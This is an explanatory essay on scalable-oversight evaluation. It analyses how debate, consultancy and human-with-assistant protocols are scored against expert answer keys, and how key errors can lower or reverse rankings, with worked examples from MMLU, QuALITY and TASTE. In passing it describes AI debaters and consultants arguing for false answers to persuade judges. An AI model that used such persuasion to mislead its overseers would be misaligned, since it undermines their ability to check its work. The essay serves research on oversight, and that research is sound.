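# Correct disagreement with a flawed answer key in tests of AI oversight

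## How overseers are scored against an expert answer key

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. It arises because chatbots are usually trained on human ratings, which push the model toward the kind of answer people rated highly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who cannot program, for example, has no good way to tell a working function from one that only looks tidy.

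Most of the proposed remedies give the person help, usually from an AI model. A protocol is a procedure for reaching a verdict, with or without such help. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared several protocols in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, while the judge questions it. In the baseline, the judge answers alone. Other protocols have a model criticize a piece of work, or let a person chat with a model and then decide. The overseer is whoever gives the verdict, whether a person, an AI model or a person with AI help.

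### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know the right answers to find out whether a protocol helps, and those are hard to get when the AI is better than everyone at the task. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, suggested practicing on tasks where some people do know the answers. The model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another, and the aim is to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a coding model with demonstrations and feedback. People who cannot code then try to get equally good results using another method.

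Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned this into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts may work with the model however they like until they are convinced that it performs well, but they may not use anything from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. The experts check the model's performance only after the non-experts have finished. Bowman and colleagues call the experts' evaluation "an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal", and problems with answer keys arise when that is no longer true.

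Their first experiment scored participants against the answers that came with the datasets instead of using experts. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes allowed per question. Participants chatted with an AI assistant, which did not see the answer choices unless they typed them in. After each answer, the screen showed the official one so that participants could learn which tactics worked. Anyone who correctly disagreed with a wrong official answer would therefore have learned that a good tactic didn't work. The assisted participants scored well below the estimated level of experts, so the quality of the official answers was not yet a pressing worry in 2022.

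Kenton and colleagues used AI models for the weaker group too, and cut each multiple-choice question down to two options, the official answer and one other picked at random. Newer work still relies on ready-made expert questions. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) takes its items from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, on which frontier models were still making many mistakes.

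In practice, the top layer of the sandwich is an answer key, a file of expert-written answers with which researchers compare the overseers' verdicts. Nobody is available to consider whether a verdict that disagrees with the key might be right.

### Score and accuracy

An overseer's score is the share of items on which the overseer agrees with the key. This can differ from the overseer's accuracy, which is the share of items the overseer gets right, but papers often report the score as "accuracy". *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seventeen AI judges, states that its "accuracy" is agreement with the labels that came with the data, except for numbers marked as human-corrected.

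For a question with two options, exactly one of them right, there are four possibilities.

| | Key right | Key wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer right** | Both right: counts as a success | Correct dissent: counts as an error |
| **Overseer wrong** | Ordinary error: counts as an error | Shared mistake: counts as a success |

In one of the MMLU questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, a widower sells farmland under a deed that limits later subdivision to two-acre lots for single-family homes, and participants must identify the type of provision. One participant asked the assistant to define the options, asked the question again in a new conversation, and chose "negative covenant", which matches the key. The key is correct here, so choosing "easement" would have been an ordinary error, and it would have been fair to mark it wrong.

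*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent that reviews contracts correctly disagreed with the answer key. The agent flagged an agreement for lacking tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. But a bug in the software that turned annotators' comments into labels had caused the agreement to be recorded as compliant, so the agent's correct answer was scored as a false positive.

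*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes a virology question in MMLU where the key's answer is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. An overseer who makes the same mistake gets the point. Gema and colleagues saw signs that models get points this way. On flawed questions in law and formal logic, models matched the key about as often as on sound ones, or more often, perhaps because they had memorized the test during training.

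Correct dissents and shared mistakes push the score in opposite directions. Write *c* for the share of items that are correct dissents and *m* for the share that are shared mistakes. Then

score = accuracy − *c* + *m*.

A score can therefore be too high as well as too low, and the two distortions can cancel without anyone noticing.

Replacing judge accuracy with a more sophisticated metric does not remove the need for a correct answer key. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject judge accuracy because a judge who believed whatever a mostly truthful model said would score very well without overseeing anything. They propose measuring how much better an AI model fares by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the model argue for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 after hearing the model argue for that. The difference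 between the natural logarithms is about +0.29. If the key has the wrong answer marked as true, the same behavior yields −0.29, and a protocol that favors honesty appears to favor lying.

### Why the problem grows as overseers improve

An overseer is marked wrong both when it makes a mistake and when it correctly disagrees with the key. As the overseer improves, its mistakes fall toward zero, but its correct disagreements do not decrease, because they depend on how often the key is wrong, and a better overseer catches more of those cases.

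On two-option questions, the overseer is more accurate than the key exactly when more than half of the overseer's answers marked wrong are actually right. The overseer's real mistakes are its ordinary errors plus the mistakes it shares with the key, and the key's real mistakes are the overseer's correct dissents plus those same shared mistakes. Since the shared mistakes count equally against both, the overseer is more accurate whenever its correct dissents outnumber its ordinary errors.

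Suppose a test has 1,000 two-option questions, the answer key is wrong on 60 of them, and the overseer is as likely to be right on those 60 as on the other 940.

| Overseer's accuracy | Correct dissents | Ordinary errors | Share of marked errors that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 188 | 20% | 76.4% |
| 90% | 54 | 94 | 36% | 85.2% |
| 94% | 56 | 56 | 50% | 88.7% |
| 98% | 59 | 19 | 76% | 92.2% |
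| 100% | 60 | 0 | 100% | 94.0% |

A perfect overseer scores 94%, and every answer marked wrong is one where the key itself is wrong. It is optimistic, though, to assume that overseers' errors are independent of the key's. Overseers who learned from the same textbooks as the key's authors, or from the test itself, will repeat some of the key's mistakes. They will then correctly disagree with the key less often and get more credit for wrong answers.

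In a real example, Li and colleagues had two AI judges, the cheap and fast JEV and the stronger GPT-6 Astra, decide whether the supplied evidence supported each of 240 answers. A team member who could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts then re-judged every answer that either judge had "missed", and an author settled the doubtful ones. GPT-6 was right on 28 of its 32 marked errors, and JEV on 24 of its 30. On the other four items where GPT-6 correctly disagreed with the label, JEV agreed with the wrong label and was scored as correct. The labels come from HaluEval, a public test set that pairs correct answers with deliberately false ones, so the counts are weak evidence of how often experts err. But as in the table, the better judge had the larger share of marked errors that were right.

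### How a key goes wrong

Simple mistakes are common. Gema and colleagues found MMLU questions where the original source gives the answer as B but the key says C. They also found questions that had lost their last option because part of the question filled the first option slot. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* mentions a test case that required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation, which no honest review would do.

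Other questions have no single right answer, or their wording doesn't settle which answer is right. Some of MMLU's law and accounting questions assume American rules without mentioning them. In one logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C wrong, although the brackets make no difference. Calling either the key or the overseer wrong on such items is misleading, and the four-way table does not apply. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI judges in software engineering, recommends reporting contested items separately, because a single overall figure for agreement with a pooled human label can hide them.

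Facts also go out of date. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), an automatically generated test of looking up facts and calculating with them, reviewers traced 35% of the errors they found to stale or incorrect data, mostly in financial filings whose figures change every quarter. Another 28% came from descriptions that fitted more than one entity. Experts did not write this answer key, but an expert's answer about a current tax rule also becomes outdated when the rule changes.

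All of this stems from limited time. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that checking every item in sets of that size takes so much work that most benchmarks rarely change after release. Two years after MMLU came out, Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to have people answer its questions, and they soon found recurring formatting errors during their pilots.

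The share of wrong answers in a key varies widely by subject. Gema and colleagues worked with fourteen experts to recheck 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that 6.49% of the full set contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. In virology, about a third of the sampled questions had a wrong key, so a researcher who tested overseers on virology alone would face a far higher error rate than the average.

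Reducing questions to two options, as Kenton and colleagues did, can remove the right answer when the key is wrong. If the keyed answer to a four-option question is wrong and exactly one of the other three is right, a random draw from those three keeps the right one only a third of the time. Otherwise both remaining options are wrong, so no overseer can disagree correctly and the item only adds noise.

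### What researchers can do about a doubtful key

Evaluators can leave the answer key unchanged. This scores every overseer by the same rule, but it limits a perfect overseer's score to the key's accuracy.

Researchers can send only the items on which the overseer and the key disagree to an adjudicator, a person or panel who decides each item afresh. They then rescore with the revised key. This is called discrepant resolution. An item can also reach the adjudicator through an appeal, in which a tested party asks for the key on that item to be reconsidered.

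Or they can re-judge a wider sample that includes items on which every tested overseer matches the key. This takes more work, but mistakes that all the overseers share with the key can be found only among those items.

Any re-judging risks incorporation bias, the error that arises when the tested overseer's own output helps decide the correct answer. For example, an adjudicator might read the overseer's argument before ruling. One safeguard is a composite reference standard, a fixed rule that combines several sources of truth and excludes the overseer under test.

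## When a better protocol gets the lower score

When all the protocols in a comparison are scored against the same answer key, a few wrong answers in it often lower every score a little and leave the best protocol in first place. The ranking can change, though, if one protocol tends to repeat the key's mistakes while another tends to catch them.

### The condition for a reversal

Take questions with two options, exactly one of them right. The key is wrong on a share *e* of them; call the other questions sound. An overseer is right on a share *r* of the sound questions and on a share *w* of the questions with a wrong key. A wrong key reverses the marking, so

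accuracy = (1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*

score = (1 − *e*)*r* + *e*(1 − *w*).

Now compare two protocols, A and B. Write Δ*r* for B's *r* minus A's, and Δ*w* for B's *w* minus A's. B's lead over A is then

in accuracy: (1 − *e*)Δ*r* + *e*Δ*w*

in score: (1 − *e*)Δ*r* − *e*Δ*w*.

B is more accurate but scores lower exactly when *e*Δ*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)|Δ*r*|. This means that the number of extra right answers B gives where the key is wrong must be larger than the difference in right answers between the protocols on the sound questions, whichever protocol is ahead there. If most of B's gains are on sound questions, B also scores higher.

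If B is instead better by the same amount *d* on both kinds of question, its lead in accuracy is *d* and its lead in score is (1 − 2*e*)*d*. With 8% of the key wrong, a ten-point lead in accuracy becomes an 8.4-point lead in score. B gets the lower score only if more than half of the key is wrong.

The same factor can also be used to estimate accuracy from a score. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small AI model to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. They tested it against labels from a larger model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. To estimate the small model's accuracy against human labels, they multiply its score by 0.95 (1 − 2*e*) and add 0.025. This assumes that the small model matches the labels equally often whether they are right or wrong. A model that matched every label would then be right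 97.5% of the time, whereas under the earlier assumption an overseer who is always right scores 97.5%.

Either assumption preserves the ranking if it holds for every protocol compared. The ranking can be wrong when one protocol copies the key's mistakes and the other doesn't.

### An example with two protocols

Suppose a test has 1,000 two-option questions and the answer key is wrong on 80 of them. Protocol A imitates the experts who wrote the key, and protocol B checks the evidence.

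| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 920 sound questions | 828 | 810 |
| Right on the 80 questions with a wrong key | 8 | 64 |
| **Accuracy** | **83.6%** | **87.4%** |
| Matches the wrong key | 72 | 16 |
| **Score** | **90.0%** | **82.6%** |
| Marked errors | 100 | 174 |
| Correct dissents among them | 8 (8%) | 64 (37%) |

B gets 56 more questions right than A where the key is wrong and 18 fewer where it is sound, so B is 3.8 points more accurate. Both differences lower B's score relative to A's, leaving B 7.4 points behind. A matches the key on 90% of questions whether the key is sound or wrong, as Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' assumption requires. B is right at fairly similar rates, 88% where the key is sound and 80% where it is wrong.

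A perfect overseer would score 92.0%. A is only two points short of that, although it is wrong on 164 questions.

Neither protocol is as accurate as the key, which is right on 92% of the questions. The better protocol can therefore get the lower score even before overseers become more accurate than the experts.

Adding more questions of the same kind would make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in score is about 1.1 points, so A's 7.4-point lead looks decisive.

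Both protocols err on the same 66 sound questions, and A's 8 correct disagreements with the key are all among B's 64. That leaves 800 questions on which both match the key, of which 784 are sound and 16 have a wrong key. At least one protocol disagrees with the key on the other 200, of which 136 are sound and 64 have a wrong key. An adjudicator who rules only on those 200 never sees the 16 questions on which both protocols match a wrong key.

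### Questions with more than two options

With three or more options, an overseer can disagree with a wrong key and still be wrong. Write *s* for the share of wrong-key questions on which the overseer picks the same wrong answer as the key. Accuracy keeps its formula, and the score becomes

score = (1 − *e*)*r* + *es*.

With two options, *s* is 1 − *w*. With more than two, *s* can be smaller, because the overseer can give a wrong answer that differs from the key's. B is more accurate but scores lower when (1 − *e*)Δ*r* + *e*Δ*w* is positive and (1 − *e*)Δ*r* + *e*Δ*s* is negative.

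Suppose A picks a third answer on 32 of the 72 wrong-key questions it gets wrong. It then matches the key on only 40 of them, and its score falls from 90.0% to 86.8% while its accuracy stays the same. If B picks a third answer on 6 of its 16, its score falls to 82.0%, and A's lead narrows to 4.8 points. Even if neither protocol ever matched a wrong key, A would still lead, 82.8% to 81.0%, because A does slightly better on sound questions and B gets no credit for its 64 correct dissents.

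*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to rule out this problem at the top of a ranking. It assumes that the key's mistakes depend only on what the right answer is, and that the key gives each right answer more often than it gives any particular wrong answer in its place. On average, a perfect classifier then scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the key's error rate, and no classifier can score higher. A classifier that copied the key would score 100%, but copying is impossible under the first assumption, because nothing about a question except its right answer helps predict where the key is wrong.

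Their proof also sets a minimum accuracy for a high scorer. If 8% of the key is wrong, evenly across two answer classes, a protocol that scores 90% must be right at least 97.6% of the time. Protocol A scores 90% but is right only 83.6% of the time, so its agreement with the key's mistakes must come from something the theorem excludes, such as reliance on the same textbook. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the more accurate of two imperfect protocols will score higher.

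### The same problem in medical tests

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. They evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one, the gold standard, which serves as the answer key. Valenstein (1990), in *Evaluating diagnostic tests with imperfect standards*, warned that the distortions can be large even when the gold standard is highly accurate. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, report one of Valenstein's hypothetical cases, in which a test that detects 98% of ill patients appears to detect 67.1%.

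A drop of that size can easily occur when the disease is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are ill. The gold standard detects all 500 but also flags 230 healthy people, so it classifies 97.7% of the patients correctly. A new test detects 490 of the ill patients and flags no healthy people. Researchers who trust the gold standard believe that 730 people are ill and that the new test found 490 of them, or 67.1%. They count 240 misses, but 230 of those patients are healthy, and the new test's disagreement with the gold standard about them is correct.

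A second new test might detect the same 490 patients and also flag the same 230 healthy people. It would appear to find 720 of 730, or 98.6%. That would make it look far better than the first test, although it is worse because it adds only false alarms.

In this example, only 2.3% of the gold standard's results are wrong, but those errors make up nearly a third of its positive results. The same problem can arise in oversight tests when the task is to find rare flaws. A key that is right about almost every item may still be wrong about many of the items it marks as flawed, so researchers who report the share of flaws caught should check the key's error rate on those items.

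Valenstein held that the direction of the distortions is predictable. Hawkins and colleagues disagree, arguing that apparent sensitivity can be too high or too low, depending on which patients the gold standard gets wrong. The formulas that Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) derive in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* suggest how both can be right. If a useful test's errors are unrelated to the gold standard's, among ill patients and among healthy ones, its apparent sensitivity is never too high, and is too low unless the gold standard never flags a healthy person. If the two tend to make the same errors, an extra term in the formula raises apparent sensitivity, possibly above the true figure.

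### Which protocols repeat the key's mistakes

A protocol is likely to behave like A if its overseer learned from the people who wrote the key, or uses the same sources. For example, an AI judge trained on experts' past verdicts may learn an outdated tax rule from them. B's overseer might look up the current rule or redo the calculation. But checking takes time and can make an overseer doubt a good answer, so B would plausibly do slightly worse on sound questions.

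Image recognition offers some evidence that high-scoring models repeat labeling mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, corrected labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared 34 trained models. On the photographs with corrected labels, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. One explanation the researchers offer is that large models are better at learning the patterns in people's labeling mistakes.

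Some of this change in the rankings may come from how the researchers found the mistakes. They used a third model, ResNet-50, to flag suspicious labels, and corrected a label only when most of the crowd workers accepted the suggested replacement. This method favors ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably also its smaller version, ResNet-18.

Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that years of choosing model designs by their scores on the original labels may have favored designs that reproduce those labels' errors. If so, researchers who try many variants of a protocol on the same test and keep the highest scorer could end up with one that resembles A, even without any training on the key. Participants who see the official answer after every question, as in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, could also come to reproduce the key's errors.

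A filter or overseer that learns from flawed answers doesn't always copy the flaws. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) found that labels from email users and third-party adjudicators had higher error rates than the best spam filters, even filters trained on labels from the same source. A filter can't learn a pattern from misclicks, but an overseer can learn a mistaken rule that experts apply consistently, and will then look like A. Something similar may explain a reversal in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), where a model trained on a test's own kind of labels lost its lead over GPT-4 after experts re-judged the disputed ones.

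### Do real keys err often enough?

Even if the algebra is correct, it may not matter much in practice. Real answer keys may contain too few errors to change a ranking, or their errors may be too unrelated to the overseers' mistakes to do so.

*BigO(Bench)* (2025) makes the best case for this view. It tests how well AI models work out how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input, or write programs that meet a given target. Software produces the labels by running the programs, and these labels match human judgments on 84% of samples for time and 82% for memory. To test whether so many errors could distort the comparison between models, the developers altered up to about 15% of the labels and rescored ten or twelve models. In all but one version of the prediction task, at most 3 of the 45 or 66 pairs of models changed order, and those pairs had close scores to begin with.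 The developers explain that every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so the errors largely cancel out when two models are compared.

Errors in an answer key cancel out of a comparison between two protocols only if both protocols match the wrong answers about equally often. In the two-protocol example, A and B are graded against the same 80 wrong keys, but A earns 72 points from those questions and B earns 16, so the errors don't cancel. In the simulation, the protocols mostly did match the wrong answers about equally often, because the developers altered labels without regard to the mistakes that particular models make.

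In the exceptional version, the memory labels were moved one step toward lower memory use, and 9 of 66 pairs changed places. Llama 4 Scout's score rose 5% in relative terms, while every other model's score fell. Nearly 60% of Scout's mistakes had been exactly one step too low, a larger share than for any other model, so more of its mistakes matched the altered labels. Protocol A's score rises for the same reason.

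*BigO(Bench)* acknowledges that rankings can change when models have learned the annotators' mistakes, but notes that its own models never trained on its labels. Tests with expert-written keys often lack that protection.

The argument that label errors are too rare to matter is harder to dismiss. Correcting the labels on the full ImageNet test left the ranking of models essentially unchanged. Mislabeled photographs with a clear correct label made up only about 3% of the test. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels if that share rose to about 9%.

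Whether the key's mistakes are too rare to reverse the ranking depends on how differently the protocols handle them. The table assumes two-option questions and shows how close two protocols' scores on sound questions must be, in percentage points, for the ranking to reverse.

| Share of the key that is wrong | B leads by 10 points where the key is wrong | B leads by 70 points where the key is wrong |
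|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3% | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 8% | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 17.5 |

If a key has very few errors, it can reverse the ranking only of protocols that are nearly tied. Many keys, including MMLU's, have more errors than that. Nahum and colleagues found error rates from 6% to 21% in samples from four datasets that test whether a text agrees with its source. They re-judged only the labels that AI models disputed, so they may have missed errors. But even at an 8% error rate, a reversal between protocols several points apart requires a large difference in how they treat the key's wrong answers, and we can't tell from *e* alone whether that difference exists.

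A researcher who knows only *e* can still rule out a reversal when the lead in score is large. An overseer's score can differ from its accuracy by at most *e*, because only questions with a wrong key can cause a difference. If two protocols' scores are more than 2*e* apart, the higher-scoring one must therefore be more accurate, however many options the questions have. With 8% of the key wrong, the lead would have to exceed 16 points, and A leads B by only 7.4. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) likewise derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes and the labeler's are not independent.

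To settle a closer contest, someone has to re-judge a random sample of questions, including agreed items, without seeing the overseers' verdicts, and then count how often each protocol picked the key's wrong answer. In the two-protocol example, a sample of 200 questions would contain about 16 wrong keys, of which A would match about 14 and B about 3. The sample is small, but it would probably show a difference that large. If the two protocols matched the wrong answers about equally often, the original ranking would probably be right. If only 1% of the key were wrong, the same sample would contain about two wrong keys, which is too few to compare the protocols, but then only a very close ranking would be in doubt.

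## What oversight experiments have done about disputed answers

The best-known experiments on AI oversight took their answer keys from existing test sets and counted every disagreement with the key as a mistake. This did little harm while overseers were well below expert level. A 2026 test is harder to interpret because its key consists of researchers' opinions about research proposals, and some AI models disagree with those opinions more often than random guessing would.

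### People with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired two groups of five people, one for MMLU and one for the timed reading test QuALITY. Each group answered 100 questions with the AI assistant and then another 100 without it. The table gives the share of answers that matched the key.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
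| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The MMLU figure for experts is only the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score. The QuALITY figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit.

Bowman and colleagues don't report rechecking the questions their participants missed. Doing so probably wouldn't have changed how the participants compared with experts. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are flawed, which would mean six or seven in a sample of 100. Even if the voters had answered all of those correctly and been marked wrong each time, their corrected accuracy would have been about 85%, still below the guess for experts.

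A recheck would have been most useful for the questions on which the voters were very confident. On 84 of the MMLU questions the vote reached the highest possible confidence, and on 16 of those it disagreed with the key. Participants sometimes believed false claims from the assistant because they sounded plausible, which may explain most of the 16, but cases where the vote was right and the key was wrong would look the same in the data.

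The researchers also excluded one person from each group. Without help, the person excluded from the MMLU group scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The person excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Excluding them fits the sandwiching design, but it removed the two people most likely to notice a wrong answer in the key.

### Debates with model judges

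Kenton and colleagues compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each, and debate won on all nine. Errors in the answer keys are unlikely to explain that result, because one of the tasks, PrOntoQA, consists of synthetic logic problems whose wrong answers are altered versions of right ones, so its key should contain few errors. The comparison between debate and a judge who answers alone is less secure. Debate helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it gave a weaker judge little or no advantage, and a flawed key could easily hide or reverse a difference that small.

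Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. In debate, where a second model argued against the choice, judges did a bit worse than in consultancy when the first model had chosen correctly and much better when it had chosen incorrectly. The researchers conclude that training an AI on judges' verdicts is less likely to amplify its mistakes if those verdicts come from debate.

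Errors in the key distort this result more as debaters improve. If a debater picks the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, that counts as a bad choice, and a judge whom the opponent persuades to reject it gets credit. Under the earlier table's assumptions, with 6% of keys wrong, a debater that is right 98% of the time would have about three quarters of its supposedly bad choices marked wrong by mistake, so judges would mostly get credit for rejecting true answers.

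Debate studies with human judges have mostly used reading comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues recount that the first experiments, with human debaters and judges on QuALITY, did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Anyone can read a QuALITY story and form a view on a disputed answer in half an hour, but few of the questions for which people want AI oversight can be checked so quickly.

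### Keys with reasons or a second opinion

An answer key that contains only letters gives an adjudicator little evidence for settling a dispute. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides a fuller key for five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Each question comes with long worked solutions, which experts either confirmed as correct or marked with specific errors. Graders can therefore deny credit to an overseer who rejects a solution for the wrong reason. If an overseer points to an error that the annotators missed, another expert can check that step, but until one does, the discovery counts as a false alarm. On some of the datasets, experts did better than the best models of the time, so their annotations could still serve as the standard.

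SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models judge whether the method in a research proposal is sound. The labels in its answer key derive from reviewers' assessments of 1,099 proposals. Experts also judged 327 of these from the proposal text alone, and their judgments are the fairer standard for an overseer who sees only that text. Where the experts' judgments differ from the labels, researchers know that the label is doubtful before they test any model.

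### Proposals for AI safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes an answer key built for a task on which experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 short proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers then rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The raters first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

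The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. A pair qualified only if one researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after the discussion. That researcher's preference is the label. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the key largely reflects the taste of two people.

The schedule allowed 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* made the same calculation and doubted that ten minutes was enough to form a considered opinion.

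Before the discussions, researchers who rated the same proposals agreed on which was better 53% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues use the 77% agreement on the final pairs as their estimate of expert accuracy. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%.

The 77% measures how often researchers agree with each other, which isn't the same as how often they are right. Suppose each is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

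*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.77,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.87. On those assumptions about 13% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect judge would score 87%. Even if every wrong label had cost Fable 5 a point, it would be right on only 73% of the pairs. It would still be a worse judge than the researchers. The labels may be better than this, since they come from the more confident raters. They could also be much worse if the researchers share a mistaken belief, because that would make them agree more.

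Baig and colleagues do not report re-judging the pairs that models got wrong, but they do have nearly as useful evidence in the ratings from the researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. These ratings didn't depend on the tested models' verdicts, and they cover pairs where the models agreed with the label as well as pairs where they disagreed. The researchers backed the label on 63 pairs, rejected it on 16, and were split or had no preference on the remaining 13.

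Fable 5 matched the label on 40 of the 63 pairs (64%) where the majority of the other researchers agreed with the label, and on 9 of the 16 (56%) where the majority rejected it. Scored against that majority instead of the labels, Fable 5 would have matched 47 of the 79 pairs rather than 49. The majority sided with Fable 5 on 7 of its 30 misses (23%), barely more than the 20% of all pairs on which they rejected the label. If Fable 5 had been catching the labelers' mistakes, its misses should have been concentrated in the pairs where the other researchers also rejected the label, but they hardly were. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the same pattern, with 45 matches against the labels and 43 against the other researchers' majority.

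There are only sixteen pairs, and the second opinions are rough because most combine one researcher's rating of the first proposal with a rating of the second proposal that may come from someone else. Still, this is the most direct evidence in these experiments on whether a model's answers that were marked wrong were actually correct, and it suggests that few were.

A second review can settle only some disagreements of this kind. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A more careful adjudicator could correct those mistakes. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and someone would have to run the experiment to find out who was right. In another 21%, they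 weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Unless someone fixes the weights in advance, those cases have no right answer to put in the key.

### Scores below chance

Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. That score doesn't by itself show whether the model has bad judgment or better judgment than its examiners.

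Luck could explain most of the scores that Baig and colleagues reported. The nineteen models they tested scored from 41% to 60%, which is almost exactly the range expected from nineteen judges who guessed. About 95% of the time, a judge who guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60%, and the range is wider in practice because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. Fable 5 does seem to have some real skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, but the order of the other models means very little.

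However, luck doesn't explain all of the results. Baig and colleagues also rescored the models without the four most frequent proposals, which left 52 pairs. Thirteen of the nineteen models then fell below 50%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27%. If the pairs were independent, a guesser would score that low less than once in a thousand tries. Reversing the model's answers would give a score of 73%, slightly above the researchers' own agreement of about 70% on these pairs. A judge that couldn't tell good proposals from bad ones would score near 50%, so a judge that scores 27% must be noticing something that the researchers also respond to and drawing the opposite conclusion.

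Some such reversals are plainly errors by the models, not correct disagreements with the key, because the models ignored an instruction, also given to the researchers, not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question. Eighteen of the 92 pairs contain two proposals written for the same question. Fable 5 matched the label on 31% of these pairs when it could see the question and on 47% when it couldn't. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised scores on these pairs by 17 points on average.

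The models and the researchers may also differ in taste. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' views on importance correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their views on novelty correlated more strongly with the labels (0.36 to 0.51) than with their own choices (−0.22 to 0.12). So the models tend to choose the project they think matters more, while the researchers' choices lean toward the one the models consider more novel. Part of this difference may again be an error, since the instructions said to mark down ideas that add nothing to published work. The rest could be a reasonable disagreement about priorities.

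Wrong labels could in principle also produce a low score, but for a judge who is right on 80% of the pairs to score 45%, at least 35% of the labels must be wrong. That is unlikely given 77% agreement, unless the researchers make the same mistakes.

In the main version of the test, models must predict how one particular researcher rated the proposals and set aside their own taste. A wrong answer is therefore a failed prediction, and it is little evidence of whether the model would have disagreed with the researcher. A second version, in which models gave their own judgment, is better suited to finding correct disagreement. Opus 5 scored 62% in that version, up from 51% in the main one, while Grok 4.5 fell from 58% to 50%.

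A new panel of researchers could separate the explanations by judging a random sample of the pairs, with more time and without seeing the labels or the models' choices. If the panel mostly confirmed the labels, the disagreements would be mostly the models' errors, at least by researchers' standards. If it often agreed with a model over the label, errors in the labels would be the better explanation. If the panel stayed divided after a long discussion, that would suggest the disagreements were a matter of taste.

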